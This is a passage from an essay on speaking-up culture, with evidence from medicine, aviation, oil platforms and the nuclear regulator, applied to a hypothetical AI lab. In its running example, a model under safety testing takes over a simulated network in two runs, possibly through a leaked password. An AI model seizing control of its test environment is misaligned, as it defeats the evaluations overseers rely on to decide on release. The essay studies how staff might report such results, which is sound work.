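The consequences of publicly correcting a claim can vary widely for AI companies. In 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, the model had found existing solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who owns the website that listed the problems as open, had listed them that way because he didn't know of any solutions. OpenAI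 staff deleted or revised their posts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Yann LeCun of Meta mocked it.

A year later OpenAI made a much larger mathematical claim and corrected part of it with far less embarrassment. On October 6, 2026, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that one sign error had ruined an argument in one of them and that the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI explained the fault in each withdrawn paper and revised 14 more.

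Weil had presented the Erdős result as settled. According to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, OpenAI released the manuscripts with a warning that results without a computer-checkable proof might contain errors, so the withdrawals didn't contradict what the company had promised. They also affected only 0.4% of the manuscripts, while the Erdős correction removed the entire achievement. A sign error is easy to demonstrate, so nobody had to argue for months about whether it was real. Because a model had written the papers, no young mathematician lost a first major result.

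Critics objected to the release mainly for reasons other than the errors. A group of professional mathematicians who want to protect their subject from AI called it a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. The mathematician Terence Tao reposted their statement.

When OpenAI criticized SWE-bench Verified, it was also correcting its own work, because it had created this version of the benchmark in 2024. Three experts had checked each problem at the time, but the faults remained. OpenAI published its audit without listing individual authors and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro.

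That recommendation was also wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws the company's advice to use it. The best models had scored 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least ten points of that score must have come from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass.

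A company can sometimes benefit from admitting that a test is bad. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to abandon SWE-bench Verified, because leaked problems can make rival models, especially open-source ones, look better. A company also has less to gain from keeping an old test once scores are high. This doesn't make the audit wrong, and OpenAI described the faults in enough detail for others to examine them. But the incentives make the case weaker evidence that companies will correct errors when doing so hurts them.

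A company with a good score to protect may not make clear how it got that score. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high ranking for its Llama 4 models on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not to the one Meta released. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions. Outsiders could at least compare the two versions, which they can't do when a lab picks the best of several internal results and publishes nothing about the rest.

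Publishing under a company's name probably makes errors easier to correct, because readers have no individual to blame. It doesn't necessarily protect the employee who finds an error, since her colleagues know whose work it was and who reported it. Neither the withdrawn manuscripts nor the abandoned benchmarks delayed an OpenAI launch. But if Ines shows that a leaked password spoiled her test, the lab will have no valid result for that part of its safety evaluation and may have to run it again. Tomas will then have to explain to the company why the model he called ready is late.

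## Training people to speak and changing how leaders behave

A lab that wants to hear from people like Ines could train them to speak up, or it could change how leaders like Tomas behave. In the model of speaking and silence, training might reduce how much status Ines stands to lose (L), because someone who uses agreed wording looks less like a troublemaker. Changing Tomas's behavior could also raise the chance that he acts on what she says (p). Researchers have tested both approaches, and one oil company seems to have gone further by changing which workers its staff admired.

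### Scripts for contradicting a superior

The two-challenge rule comes from the US Army's aviation manual. A doctor who runs simulation training explains in IHI's *Video Transcript* that a crew member who sees a colleague do something unsafe points it out, and does so again if the colleague doesn't respond. If the second challenge also fails, the crew member may take over the colleague's critical duties. Hospitals have adapted the rule so that anyone can call a halt when a patient's life or limb is at risk.

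Graded assertiveness is a similar technique in which the speaker starts gently and becomes firmer. In one common version, a nurse first says that she is concerned, then that she is uncomfortable, and finally that this is a safety issue. Ines might begin by asking Tomas whether he has seen the two runs in which the model took over the network. If he dismissed the question, she could say she was worried that the result was real, and then that nobody should release the model until someone had checked. A question is an easy way to start, and Tomas could not mistake the final statement for a passing remark.

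A script has to be simple enough to remember under pressure. Social work students in one study liked a wallet card with six steps for a difficult conversation, but found the steps too hard to follow in practice.

The two-challenge rule also depends on its final step, in which the copilot takes the controls. The copilot then no longer has to persuade the captain, so p hardly matters. Ines can't take over a release, and if her lab taught her the rule without giving her any power to stop the launch, Tomas could still go ahead after she had challenged him twice.

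### Trials of training

Pian-Smith, Simon and Minehart (2009) taught the two-challenge rule to residents, who are doctors training in a specialty. The residents became better at speaking up to other physicians in simulated obstetric cases.

Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, tested a 50-minute workshop on speaking up with 71 fully qualified anesthesiologists. Thirty-five took the workshop before a simulated operation, and 36 took it afterwards. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anesthesiologist each gave them a reason to object. The two groups did not differ significantly in speaking up in any of the three situations.

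The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If half of untrained doctors would speak up, a trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80% with training, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. Still, the result suggests that a short workshop does not produce a large improvement.

When the anesthesiologists discussed the exercise afterwards, the obstacles they mentioned most included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and fear of repercussions. They described knowing the other person well as both an obstacle and a help. They also said it helped to have a script, to be certain of the consequences or to get a second opinion. A workshop can give Ines a script, but she would still not know whether someone had left a password in the file.

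Other studies of training have also had mixed results. *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces* (Jones, Blake and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 34 attempts to help healthcare staff and students raise concerns, and most of the results were inconclusive. The vast majority of the researchers measured people's perceptions, or how they behaved in a classroom or simulator, rather than whether they spoke up at work. Some took no measurements before the training, so they could not show that anything had improved.

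One of the better results came from a trial in which anesthesia nurses and residents who learned to be assertive were more likely to speak up than those who took only a general teamwork course. This suggests that a lab shouldn't expect teamwork training to get people to raise objections unless it also teaches them how.

In several studies, the benefits of training seemed to disappear when it came to challenging senior people. After a course in South Korea, medical students felt more confident about raising colleagues' errors, but still had little confidence about raising senior doctors' errors. Nursing students in the United States also became more confident in general, but found it no easier to challenge people with more authority. In Iran, nurses who attended empowerment workshops rated their hospital higher for open communication, but their ratings of how often staff reported events did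 not change significantly.

One American medical school required its students to speak up during their hospital placements to try to correct or improve one situation. They all did, though 86% found it difficult and 12 reported negative reactions. Jones and colleagues criticize the researchers for saying too little about whether it was right to force students to do this and how the school protected them. Still, the exercise shows that many people who find speaking up hard can do it when they have to.

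### Crew resource management and accidents

Much of this training descends from crew resource management, which airlines developed after several crashes in the 1970s in which crews failed to share or act on what they knew. It teaches crews to speak up, listen, divide the work and check one another's decisions. In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of such training in aviation. They found that crews generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behavior as intended, but could not establish whether it made flying safer.

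Crashes are so rare that it would be very hard to show that the training prevents them. If untrained crews crashed once in a million flights and training halved that rate, researchers would need data on about 46 million flights by each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Regulators in much of the world now require the training, so few untrained crews are left to study. Airlines also introduced better simulators and cockpit warning systems over the same decades, and nobody can say exactly how much of the long fall in crashes came from teaching crews to talk to one another.

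The training certainly doesn't end silence, since the crews who told Bienefeld and Grote that they often kept quiet had unusually thorough safety training.

One group of researchers trained hospital interns in communication techniques from aviation. The interns' knowledge and their attitudes to speaking up improved, but their behavior did not. This is weaker evidence against the training than it seems, because the researchers judged behavior by how the interns broke bad news to patients and families. The course does not appear to have covered that, and it is quite different from telling a senior doctor that he is wrong.

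### Leaders who invite criticism

Leaders can undo an effort to get staff to speak up. Jones and colleagues describe a project that set up forums for staff to raise problems safely. The forums failed at seven of 25 sites. At each of the seven, a key leader, usually the physician or practice manager, had kept control of the agenda or suppressed criticism, and staff gave up trying to speak.

Some hospitals send executives onto the wards to ask about safety concerns, and expect them to fix the problems they hear about. In one program, the share of participants who said they were reporting more incidents rose from 30% to 90.5% over six years. Other methods of detecting errors had missed 73% of the issues participants raised, and the hospital resolved 96% of the issues raised. But where executives responded poorly, staff felt disrespected and became less willing to take part in later efforts.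 So an executive who asks Ines about her concerns and then ignores them could do more harm than one who never asks.

Coutifaris and Grant (2022), in *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, compared leaders who ask for criticism with leaders who tell their teams about criticism they have already received. In their first study, both habits in chief executives predicted board members' perceptions of psychological safety in the top management team. This could mean that openness makes teams feel safe, or that executives open up when their teams already get on well.

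Coutifaris and Grant then ran an experiment that randomly assigned leaders to ask for criticism or to share criticism they had received. A year later, sharing had made teams feel safer, while asking had not. Interviews two years after the experiment suggested why. Leaders who asked for criticism often became defensive or did not act on it, and the openness faded. Those who shared criticism had publicly committed to keep doing so. Their employees opened up in return and gave them more useful feedback, and the teams developed lasting habits. These leaders did not lose their reputation for competence.

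Tomas could ask "Does anyone have concerns?" at the end of a meeting, but Ines would have to guess what would happen if she said yes. If he instead told the team that a colleague had criticized him for announcing release dates before the tests were finished, she would learn that somebody had challenged him and kept his respect. She might lower her estimate of L. The newer researchers who copy Tomas would also see that a person can be famous for a large bet and still take a doubt seriously.

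However, a leader can choose which criticism to share. If Tomas admitted only to working too hard, or to being too ambitious for his critics, he could make boldness look even better. The experiment also can't show whether people reported more problems, because it measured how safe they felt.

### Emails to a thousand managers

Changing how leaders behave can take few resources. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, ran a randomized trial with about 1,000 teams and more than 7,000 employees at Sandoz, then part of the drug company Novartis. Most of the employees worked in drug development or sales. For six weeks, managers of two-thirds of the teams received emails encouraging them to hold weekly one-to-one meetings with each team member.

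Half of these managers also received a page of advice on finding out what mattered to each employee as a person, such as career hopes or time with family. The other half received advice on removing obstacles to people's work. The remaining managers heard only that the company was studying meeting habits.

Castro and colleagues measured psychological safety by asking employees how far they agreed, from 0 to 100, that their team valued different perspectives and that they felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues. About 500 teams had enough answers to compare. The average score started at about 83. It rose 1.8 points (about 16% of a standard deviation) more in teams whose managers focused on personal needs than in the comparison group. Teams whose managers focused on tasks gained 0.8 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

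The gain was small partly because managers were free to ignore the emails, and partly because many teams already felt safe. The third of teams that had felt least safe gained 4.4 points from the focus on personal needs. The focus on tasks made a clear difference only in the middle third, which gained 3.0 points. In a later version of the paper, Castro and colleagues report that the meetings worked particularly well for junior leaders and majority-male teams. A lab might therefore get more from this approach by starting with the teams that feel least safe, though it would have to know which they are.

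The company also asked employees whether they felt free to speak their minds without fear of negative consequences, which is closer to what worries Ines. The focus on personal needs made almost no difference to their answers (0.2 points), but the margin of error runs from about −1.6 to +2.1, so the gain could have been as large as the one within teams. The question was also about the whole company, and a good talk with their own manager may do little to change what employees expect from everyone else.

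People at the company had hoped psychological safety would make staff more likely to report misconduct and ethical problems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The trial counted meetings and survey answers but didn't count reports of such problems. It also ended after six weeks, when the new meetings may still have been a pleasant surprise.

Ines might find the task-focused meeting more useful, even though it did less for most teams. If Tomas asked her what was getting in the way of her best work, she could answer that she needed three days to check a strange test result, without challenging his promise.

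### The oil platforms

None of these experiments tried to change whom people admired. The closest case is Robin Ely and Debra Meyerson's study of two oil platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, which examined how a workforce about 90% male had stopped competing to look tough. They interviewed workers over 19 months, visiting each platform five times, and a woman on their research team worked there for a month as an entry-level operator (Lee, 2013). They also drew on published studies of men in other dangerous jobs, such as mining and fighting wildfires (Work in Progress, *Undoing Gender*, 2011).

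Older workers remembered a different culture. A manager told the researchers that field foremen used to be "like a pack of lions", led by whoever could outperform, outshout and intimidate the rest. That leader's status came from both skill and fear. Workers avoided asking for help or admitting mistakes, and people who didn't posture risked ridicule.

The company began a large safety program in the mid-1990s. It put up signs with messages such as "no one gets hurt" and told workers to speak up whenever they were unsure. It also taught every worker how to shut down the platform and told them to do so if they thought safety required it. Like the last step of the two-challenge rule, this let a worker who saw a danger act without having to persuade anyone first.

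The company also began to reward the skills that the job required, where it had once rewarded what Lee calls "the biggest baddest roughnecks". Workers who behaved too aggressively missed promotion because they discouraged others from speaking. One operator said that the most respected worker was someone who knew what he was doing or took the time to find out. By that standard, Ines would gain respect by asking for three days to check the test.

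Workers also came to treat mistakes differently. One platform set up a "Millionaire Club" to honor people whose errors had cost the company a million dollars. *How male oil rig staff learned to lose their machismo* (Jarrett, 2010) explains that the name was a joke about an IBM club for successful salespeople. Ely and Meyerson wrote that membership was "a mark of being human" rather than something shameful. A lab could do something similar for researchers who ruin expensive training runs, but it would only work if members kept their jobs and computing budgets.

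People applied the new norm outside their work too. Harvard Magazine's *Manhood Reconsidered* describes a rough helicopter flight on which one man said, "I don't feel safe." The others took him seriously and tried to fix the problem. At OceanGate, by contrast, a director told a worried contractor that she lacked an "explorer mindset".

Accidents fell by 84% across the company, and production reached a record high. Workers and managers credited the safety program. If the change in norms caused the fall in accidents, this case would be the best evidence from any industry that people are safer when their colleagues stop admiring daring.

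### Why the 84% proves less than it seems to

Ely and Meyerson watched only two platforms, while the 84% figure is for the whole company. They did not compare the company with a similar one that had no safety program. They also arrived years after the program began, so they relied on workers' memories of the old culture. People who had disliked the changes may have left by then.

The program changed many things at once. Workers gained the power to stop production and a new idea of what made someone admirable, and either could have prevented accidents. NPR's *Invisibilia* (2016), which names the company as Shell, describes another part of the effort. While Shell was building Ursa, a huge new platform, Ursa's manager brought more than 100 workers to New Orleans for group sessions to talk about their childhoods, failed relationships and fears. The sessions ran from six in the morning until 11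 at night. One man wept over his son's terminal illness, and nobody mocked him. Another was so exhausted that he briefly forgot his own name and had to see a doctor. Ely told NPR only that greater openness had contributed to the fall in accidents.

Accidents were also falling at other companies. *Incident Rates for 1996-2004 Performance Measures*, published by BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, shows that the rate of recordable injuries and illnesses across participating companies fell 65%, from 3.39 in 1996 to 1.20 in 2004. World Oil's *Offshore Safety* reports that the rate had already fallen by almost 49% by 2001. By 2007 it was down to 0.85, 75% below the 1996 level, according to *Incident Rates for 2004*.

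Suppose Shell had 100 accidents before the program and would have followed the industry trend without it. The industry's 65% fall would have left it with 35 accidents, but its actual fall of 84% left 16. The company's own efforts therefore prevented 19 accidents, less than a quarter of the total reduction of 84. If the 49% fall is the right comparison, they prevented 35. The right figure depends on which years the 84% covers. Other companies may also have been changing their cultures, in which case the comparison understates what such changes can achieve.

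Accident counts also depend on what people report, as Edmondson found with drug errors. The true fall would be larger than 84% if Shell's workers became more willing to report injuries, and smaller if they hid minor ones to protect a good safety record.

A company can also have few injuries and still be heading for a disaster. The National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* notes that the industry had gone many years without a catastrophic accident before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. A lab that counted only small, frequent errors could likewise miss the risk of a rare and severe one.

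Ely and Meyerson nevertheless thought their findings applied to office jobs, and they named scientists as an example of people who may use work to prove their masculinity. Ely was more doubtful when she spoke to Harvard Magazine. Platform workers lived together for two weeks at a time, which made them easy to reach, and they badly wanted to avoid being killed or maimed. She said people in corporate offices lack "that compelling incentive to change", and Ines and Tomas lack it too.

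The daring was also of a different kind, because a man who lifts a heavy pipe alone risks injury, whereas Tomas staked money and reputation on an idea. Shell could condemn physical risk-taking without giving up anything it valued. A lab needs some people to make large research bets, so it would have to keep admiring boldness about ideas but stop admiring boldness about releases. There is no evidence from the platforms on whether a group can do that.

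### Willingness, speech and harm

The trials are hard to compare because researchers measured different things. Some asked people how they felt, some observed whether they spoke up, and very few measured whether harm decreased.

| Intervention | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders ask for criticism | Psychological safety | No effect after a year |
| Leaders share criticism | Psychological safety | Higher after a year |
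| One-to-one meetings about personal needs | Psychological safety | Up 1.8 points out of 100 after six weeks |
| Two-challenge rule, residents | Speaking up in a simulator | Improved toward other physicians |
| Workshop, qualified anesthesiologists | Speaking up in a simulator | No significant difference |
| Crew resource management | Attitudes and behavior | Generally improved |
| | Flight safety | Not established |
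| Oil company's safety program | Accidents | Down 84%, with no control group |

The best experiments on leaders measured feelings, and the most impressive fall in harm comes from a case without a control group. The largest effect on whether people spoke up came from the surgeon who encouraged medical students to question him, but the students were in a simulator and he was following a script.

In one study that Jones and colleagues reviewed, ten American hospitals tried to improve their culture through workshops and online resources. The culture changed substantially in six of them, and staff there said they were not afraid to speak up. Death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell more in those six than in the four where culture did not change. But the hospitals that improved may have had better managers or more money, which could have saved lives in other ways.

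Even if training makes people speak more, the benefit depends on whether leaders act on what they hear. As an invented example, suppose a lab's researchers recognize 100 real dangers and report 60 of them, and leaders act on one report in ten. The lab deals with six dangers. Training that raised the number of reports to 80 would bring this to eight, and training that led researchers to report all 100 would bring it only to ten. If leaders instead acted on three in ten of the original 60 reports, the lab would deal with 18.

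## Procedures that ask for objections

Ines might find it easier to report the two runs if her lab made everyone name a doubt before each release. Someone who volunteers a doubt gives her colleagues a reason to question her nerve. Suppose half of a team's members are timid and half are bold, and that 40% of the timid ones would volunteer a particular doubt, compared with 10% of the bold ones. Someone who volunteers it then has an 80% chance of being timid. If a rule makes everyone state a doubt, the chance is 50% for every member. In the model of speaking and silence, the rule lowers L, the status a speaker could lose.

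The same rule can make doubts less informative. If ten people must each name one, Tomas will hear ten whether or not the model is safe, and he may come to treat them as a formality. Hospitals, nuclear regulators, journals and AI conferences have faced some version of this problem.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which a team goes through aloud before the anesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are technical, such as whether the patient has received antibiotics in time. For others, team members introduce themselves, and the surgeon, anesthetist and nurses each mention any concerns about the case. A nurse who points out missing equipment at that moment is answering a question, so she doesn't have to interrupt a surgeon.

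*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths fell by almost half. The World Health Organization estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's health service began a national program within weeks.

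Ontario then made its hospitals publicly report how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before 101 hospitals adopted one with the three months after, and found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% |
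| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, eight hospitals | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

With more than 200,000 operations, the Ontario study was easily large enough to detect a gain like the earlier one. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 20% in the odds of death to a very slight rise. A 20% fall would still have been worthwhile, as it would have meant about 150 fewer deaths in those three months.

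Staff in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations. Hospitals there reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape doubts such figures. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% for patients whose checklists were fully completed and did not fall for the rest. That comparison probably overstates the checklist's benefit, because staff may skip items when a patient is already in serious trouble.

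Another possibility is that the checklist works only where people want it. In *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, Urbach told HospiMedica that a hospital can change its culture by developing such a tool itself, but that an order from above may not have the same effect. Most studies that found large gains had combined a checklist with extensive team training. Ontario did not require training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of special program. Supporters of the checklist seem to accept part of this criticism. In *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, Berry and colleagues describe a voluntary twelve-part program in South Carolina, which they built because they thought surgical teams had to change their behavior for the checklist to work.

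The early gains may also have had other causes. Haynes and colleagues compared hospitals' results with their own earlier results, and staff who know researchers are watching may take more care. Journals are more likely to publish a success than a failure. When Urbach and colleagues wrote, nobody had shown in a randomized trial that the checklist worked.

Death rates can't show whether nurses spoke more freely, since fewer patients might die because they got their antibiotics on time. For a lab, the Ontario results are mainly a warning about completion rates. A tick beside "Team members have raised any concerns" on every release form shows the board only that someone ticked the box. A checklist also directs attention to the problems its designers foresaw, and Ines's two strange runs might not fit any item.

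### Imagining that the project has failed

A premortem lets people criticize a plan without saying that they doubt it. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) wanted to make it safe for knowledgeable dissenters to speak up during a project's planning stage. *The premortem*, by Collins, describes the steps. The leader explains the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all. The manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

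In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for planning air campaigns. A member who had said nothing until the premortem pointed out that it would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

A premortem may change what earns respect. The person who thinks of a cause of failure that everyone else missed looks clever, whereas someone who lists ways to fail in an ordinary meeting can seem negative. However, researchers have mostly measured confidence in the plan, not whom the team admired afterwards.

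Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons or only cons. Their confidence also rose more than the other groups' after they thought of solutions. Both changes would be ideal if the plan was weak and the solutions were good, but the students' confidence is not evidence of either.

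An experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins also describes, comes closer to showing that premortems find real problems. They put 101 experienced program managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Experts scored the answers without knowing which method each team had used. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and were better at foreseeing rare problems that had arisen in the real project.

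People can also use a premortem to excuse themselves. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted sports results, pursued health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure lowered their confidence, but they put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to act to improve their results. The participants judged their own prospects alone, and teammates might have challenged their excuses. But Tomas's team could still list many outside threats, such as rival launches and chip shortages, and leave out a test that nobody had checked.

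A lab could collect the lists privately before any meeting. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found no significant difference in confidence between students who did the exercise alone and those who did it in groups, but a sample of only 43 students could easily have missed a moderate difference. Timing matters more for Ines, because a premortem two days before a release may produce good questions that nobody has time to answer.

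### An appointed critic

From 1587 to 1983 the Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood. An appointed critic loses little status by objecting, because everyone knows that objecting is the job. For the same reason, colleagues may not take the objections seriously.

*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes a study in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared sincere dissent with assigned devil's advocacy. Participants sat at a table behind partitions and discussed an injury claim by computer. They saw views that seemed to come from three other people but that the researchers had written in advance. In some groups, one person argued for much higher compensation and was presented either as sincere or as a devil's advocate chosen by the experimenter. The arguments were the same in both cases. Participants who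 thought the dissent was sincere considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons why their original view was right.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether a devil's advocate is more effective when the group knows that person believes the arguments. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed objections from a script, which was the same in every version of the experiment. In three versions, the accomplice played devil's advocate, and the group knew that the accomplice agreed with the objections, knew that the accomplice disagreed, or did not know the accomplice's view. In the fourth, the accomplice appeared to dissent sincerely, without having been asked to. Afterwards, only participants who had faced the apparently sincere dissenter came up with more and better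 solutions.

Nemeth suggests that role-playing a dissenter doesn't take the courage that real dissent does, and that people engage less with someone whose mind they can't change. If people listen to a dissenter partly because she is taking a risk, a procedure that makes objecting safe lowers L but may also lower p, the chance that she changes the decision.

An appointed critic may still be useful despite the results of these experiments. The accomplice's "sincere" dissent was also an act, so its effect depended on whether listeners believed it. The researchers measured people's thoughts and ideas, not whether they caught an error. A critic who can point to two alarming entries in a log may not need to seem sincere. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), three-person groups repeatedly divided money between two options. Groups became less inclined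 to keep backing a losing option when their members had disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. A critic may therefore help most by drawing out doubts people already have.

A language model could also play devil's advocate. *Voice for the Voiceless* describes a test of this in groups whose members had unequal power. Junior members' experiences varied with the role the model played, and anonymity came at the expense of recognition. If a model raised the two runs on Ines's behalf, she would avoid being called timid but would get no credit for finding them.

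### Dissent that requires a written reply

Before the Challenger launch, managers overruled a warning. A formal dissent process requires managers who do this to explain their decision in writing. NASA's project rules now let people agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent, which goes to higher management with the reasoning on both sides. The second option lets someone put a doubt on record without starting a dispute.

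The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power, has two processes for staff to raise objections. *Chillin’ at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) explains that staff who review a draft document can refuse to concur with it. Staff who disagree with an established position can file a differing professional opinion. Under the NRC's (2023) rules for these opinions, employees should first talk to their supervisors. If that fails, they submit the opinion on a form and help choose a panel of knowledgeable colleagues, who report to a senior manager. The manager must give the employee a reasoned decision, which the employee can appeal.

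Under the rules, managers should also consider recognizing people whose opinions prove valuable, a small attempt to attach status to dissent. The agency aims to decide within 135 business days and to settle an appeal within another 77, about ten months in all. Some cases can take a faster route, but Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) still recommends quicker decisions and responses scaled to the safety significance of the issue. Ines, who has two days, would need a much faster process.

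Employees have distrusted these processes for decades. According to an audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, assessments in 1987, 1989 and 1994 all found that staff feared reprisals. The NRC (2014) called its process for differing opinions sound and wrote that most staff would be willing to use it. But staff had filed only 28 opinions since 2004, which in a workforce of roughly 3,700 is about one a year for every 1,300 employees.

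People who did object often reported bad consequences. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three-quarters of respondents to a 2013 survey about non-concurrence said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards. Such surveys can be tiny. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, worked out that about nine people had answered a similar survey on differing opinions in 2013. In 2016 every respondent reported a negative consequence, but there may have been only one. Poor reviews can also have other causes.

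Surveys of the whole staff are more reliable. Lochbaum, who wrote for an advocacy group that often criticizes the agency, reports that 68% of employees in 2015 said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. Of 2,802 employees, 2,132 answered a 2020 survey for the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2020). Fewer than half of their answers about the dissent processes were favorable, and non-supervisors gave significantly lower ratings. Some of the other answers may have come from people with no opinion, since so few ever use the processes. Staff remained comfortable expressing different views to co-workers. In interviews before the survey, some said the agency strongly encouraged people to raise concerns, but that doing so could carry a stigma.

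*Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process*, by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, found that process valuable and generally working as intended, so distrust doesn't prove that such processes fail. Written objections also last, and others can request them later. In September 2026, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the agency for non-concurrences while the agency was rewriting many of its safety rules. A manager who expects such a request has a reason to answer objections carefully, but an employee may also soften an objection that strangers could read.

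A written reply can still be a formality if the manager just thanks the employee and restates the original decision. The process also suits people who already hold a firm view. Ines, who only has a question about a password, has no differing opinion to file.

### Deciding before the results arrive

Scientific journals can reduce some of the prestige of a positive result by accepting a paper before anyone knows the result. For a registered report, researchers submit their question and methods, and reviewers ask for changes. The journal then promises to publish the study whatever the result, if the researchers follow the plan. This gives researchers less reason to hide a disappointing result.

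*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Researchers found support for their first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. If both groups tested equally promising ideas, 44 out of 100 ordinary studies would succeed. Assuming every success is published, successes could make up 96% of published papers only if researchers left all but a few of the 56 failures unpublished or turned them into successes through selective analysis.

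The two groups probably did not test equally promising ideas. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, sometimes because someone already doubted them, and researchers may choose this format when they expect a negative result. Some of the gap therefore reflects what researchers chose to study. But the gap is so wide that selective reporting probably accounts for much of it.

A lab could use the same idea for safety tests. Before the overnight test, Tomas's team could have written down how many runs it would do, what would count as a takeover, and that any takeover would postpone the release until someone had explained it. Ines could then report that the condition had been met, and the release would be postponed under the rule without her having to ask. This would help her more than encouraging her to speak. But a team under pressure could set the limit just above the result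 it expects, and a plan can't cover behavior that nobody imagined. If people start to think only results named in the plan count, they may say less about everything else.

### Checklists in machine learning

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners to design a checklist for making AI systems fairer. Fairness work often depended on individuals who pushed for it themselves. The practitioners thought a checklist could strengthen these people's position by making their questions part of the normal process, which is close to lowering L. They also worried that teams would reduce difficult questions to box-ticking. The study did not test whether using a checklist changed any product.

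Conferences have tried checklists on a much larger scale. In 2019 NeurIPS introduced one that asked authors, for example, how many runs they did and how they chose their settings. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half to nearly three-quarters in a year. The conference had also begun encouraging authors to share code, so the checklist may explain only part of the increase.

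Bianchi and colleagues counted more errors per NeurIPS paper in 2025 than in 2021, although authors had to complete the checklist during that period. This doesn't mean the checklist failed, because authors use it to state what they have reported, and it doesn't require anyone to recheck their formulas.

In 2020 NeurIPS also required authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, and a year later it moved the subject into the checklist. When every author has to mention possible harms, no one looks disloyal to the field for doing so. But an author can meet the requirement with a sentence about misuse that would fit almost any paper. As with the card game AI teams played, people may find it easier to discuss harm in general than a flaw in their own project.

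### A worked release review

A lab could combine several of these ideas by asking for private written estimates before anyone discusses a release. In this invented example, a coordinator who doesn't report to Tomas sends the full test logs to five reviewers and asks how likely it is that the model could take over the simulated network without a leaked password. Each reviewer responds without seeing the others' answers, giving a probability, their main reason and the easiest check that could change their mind.

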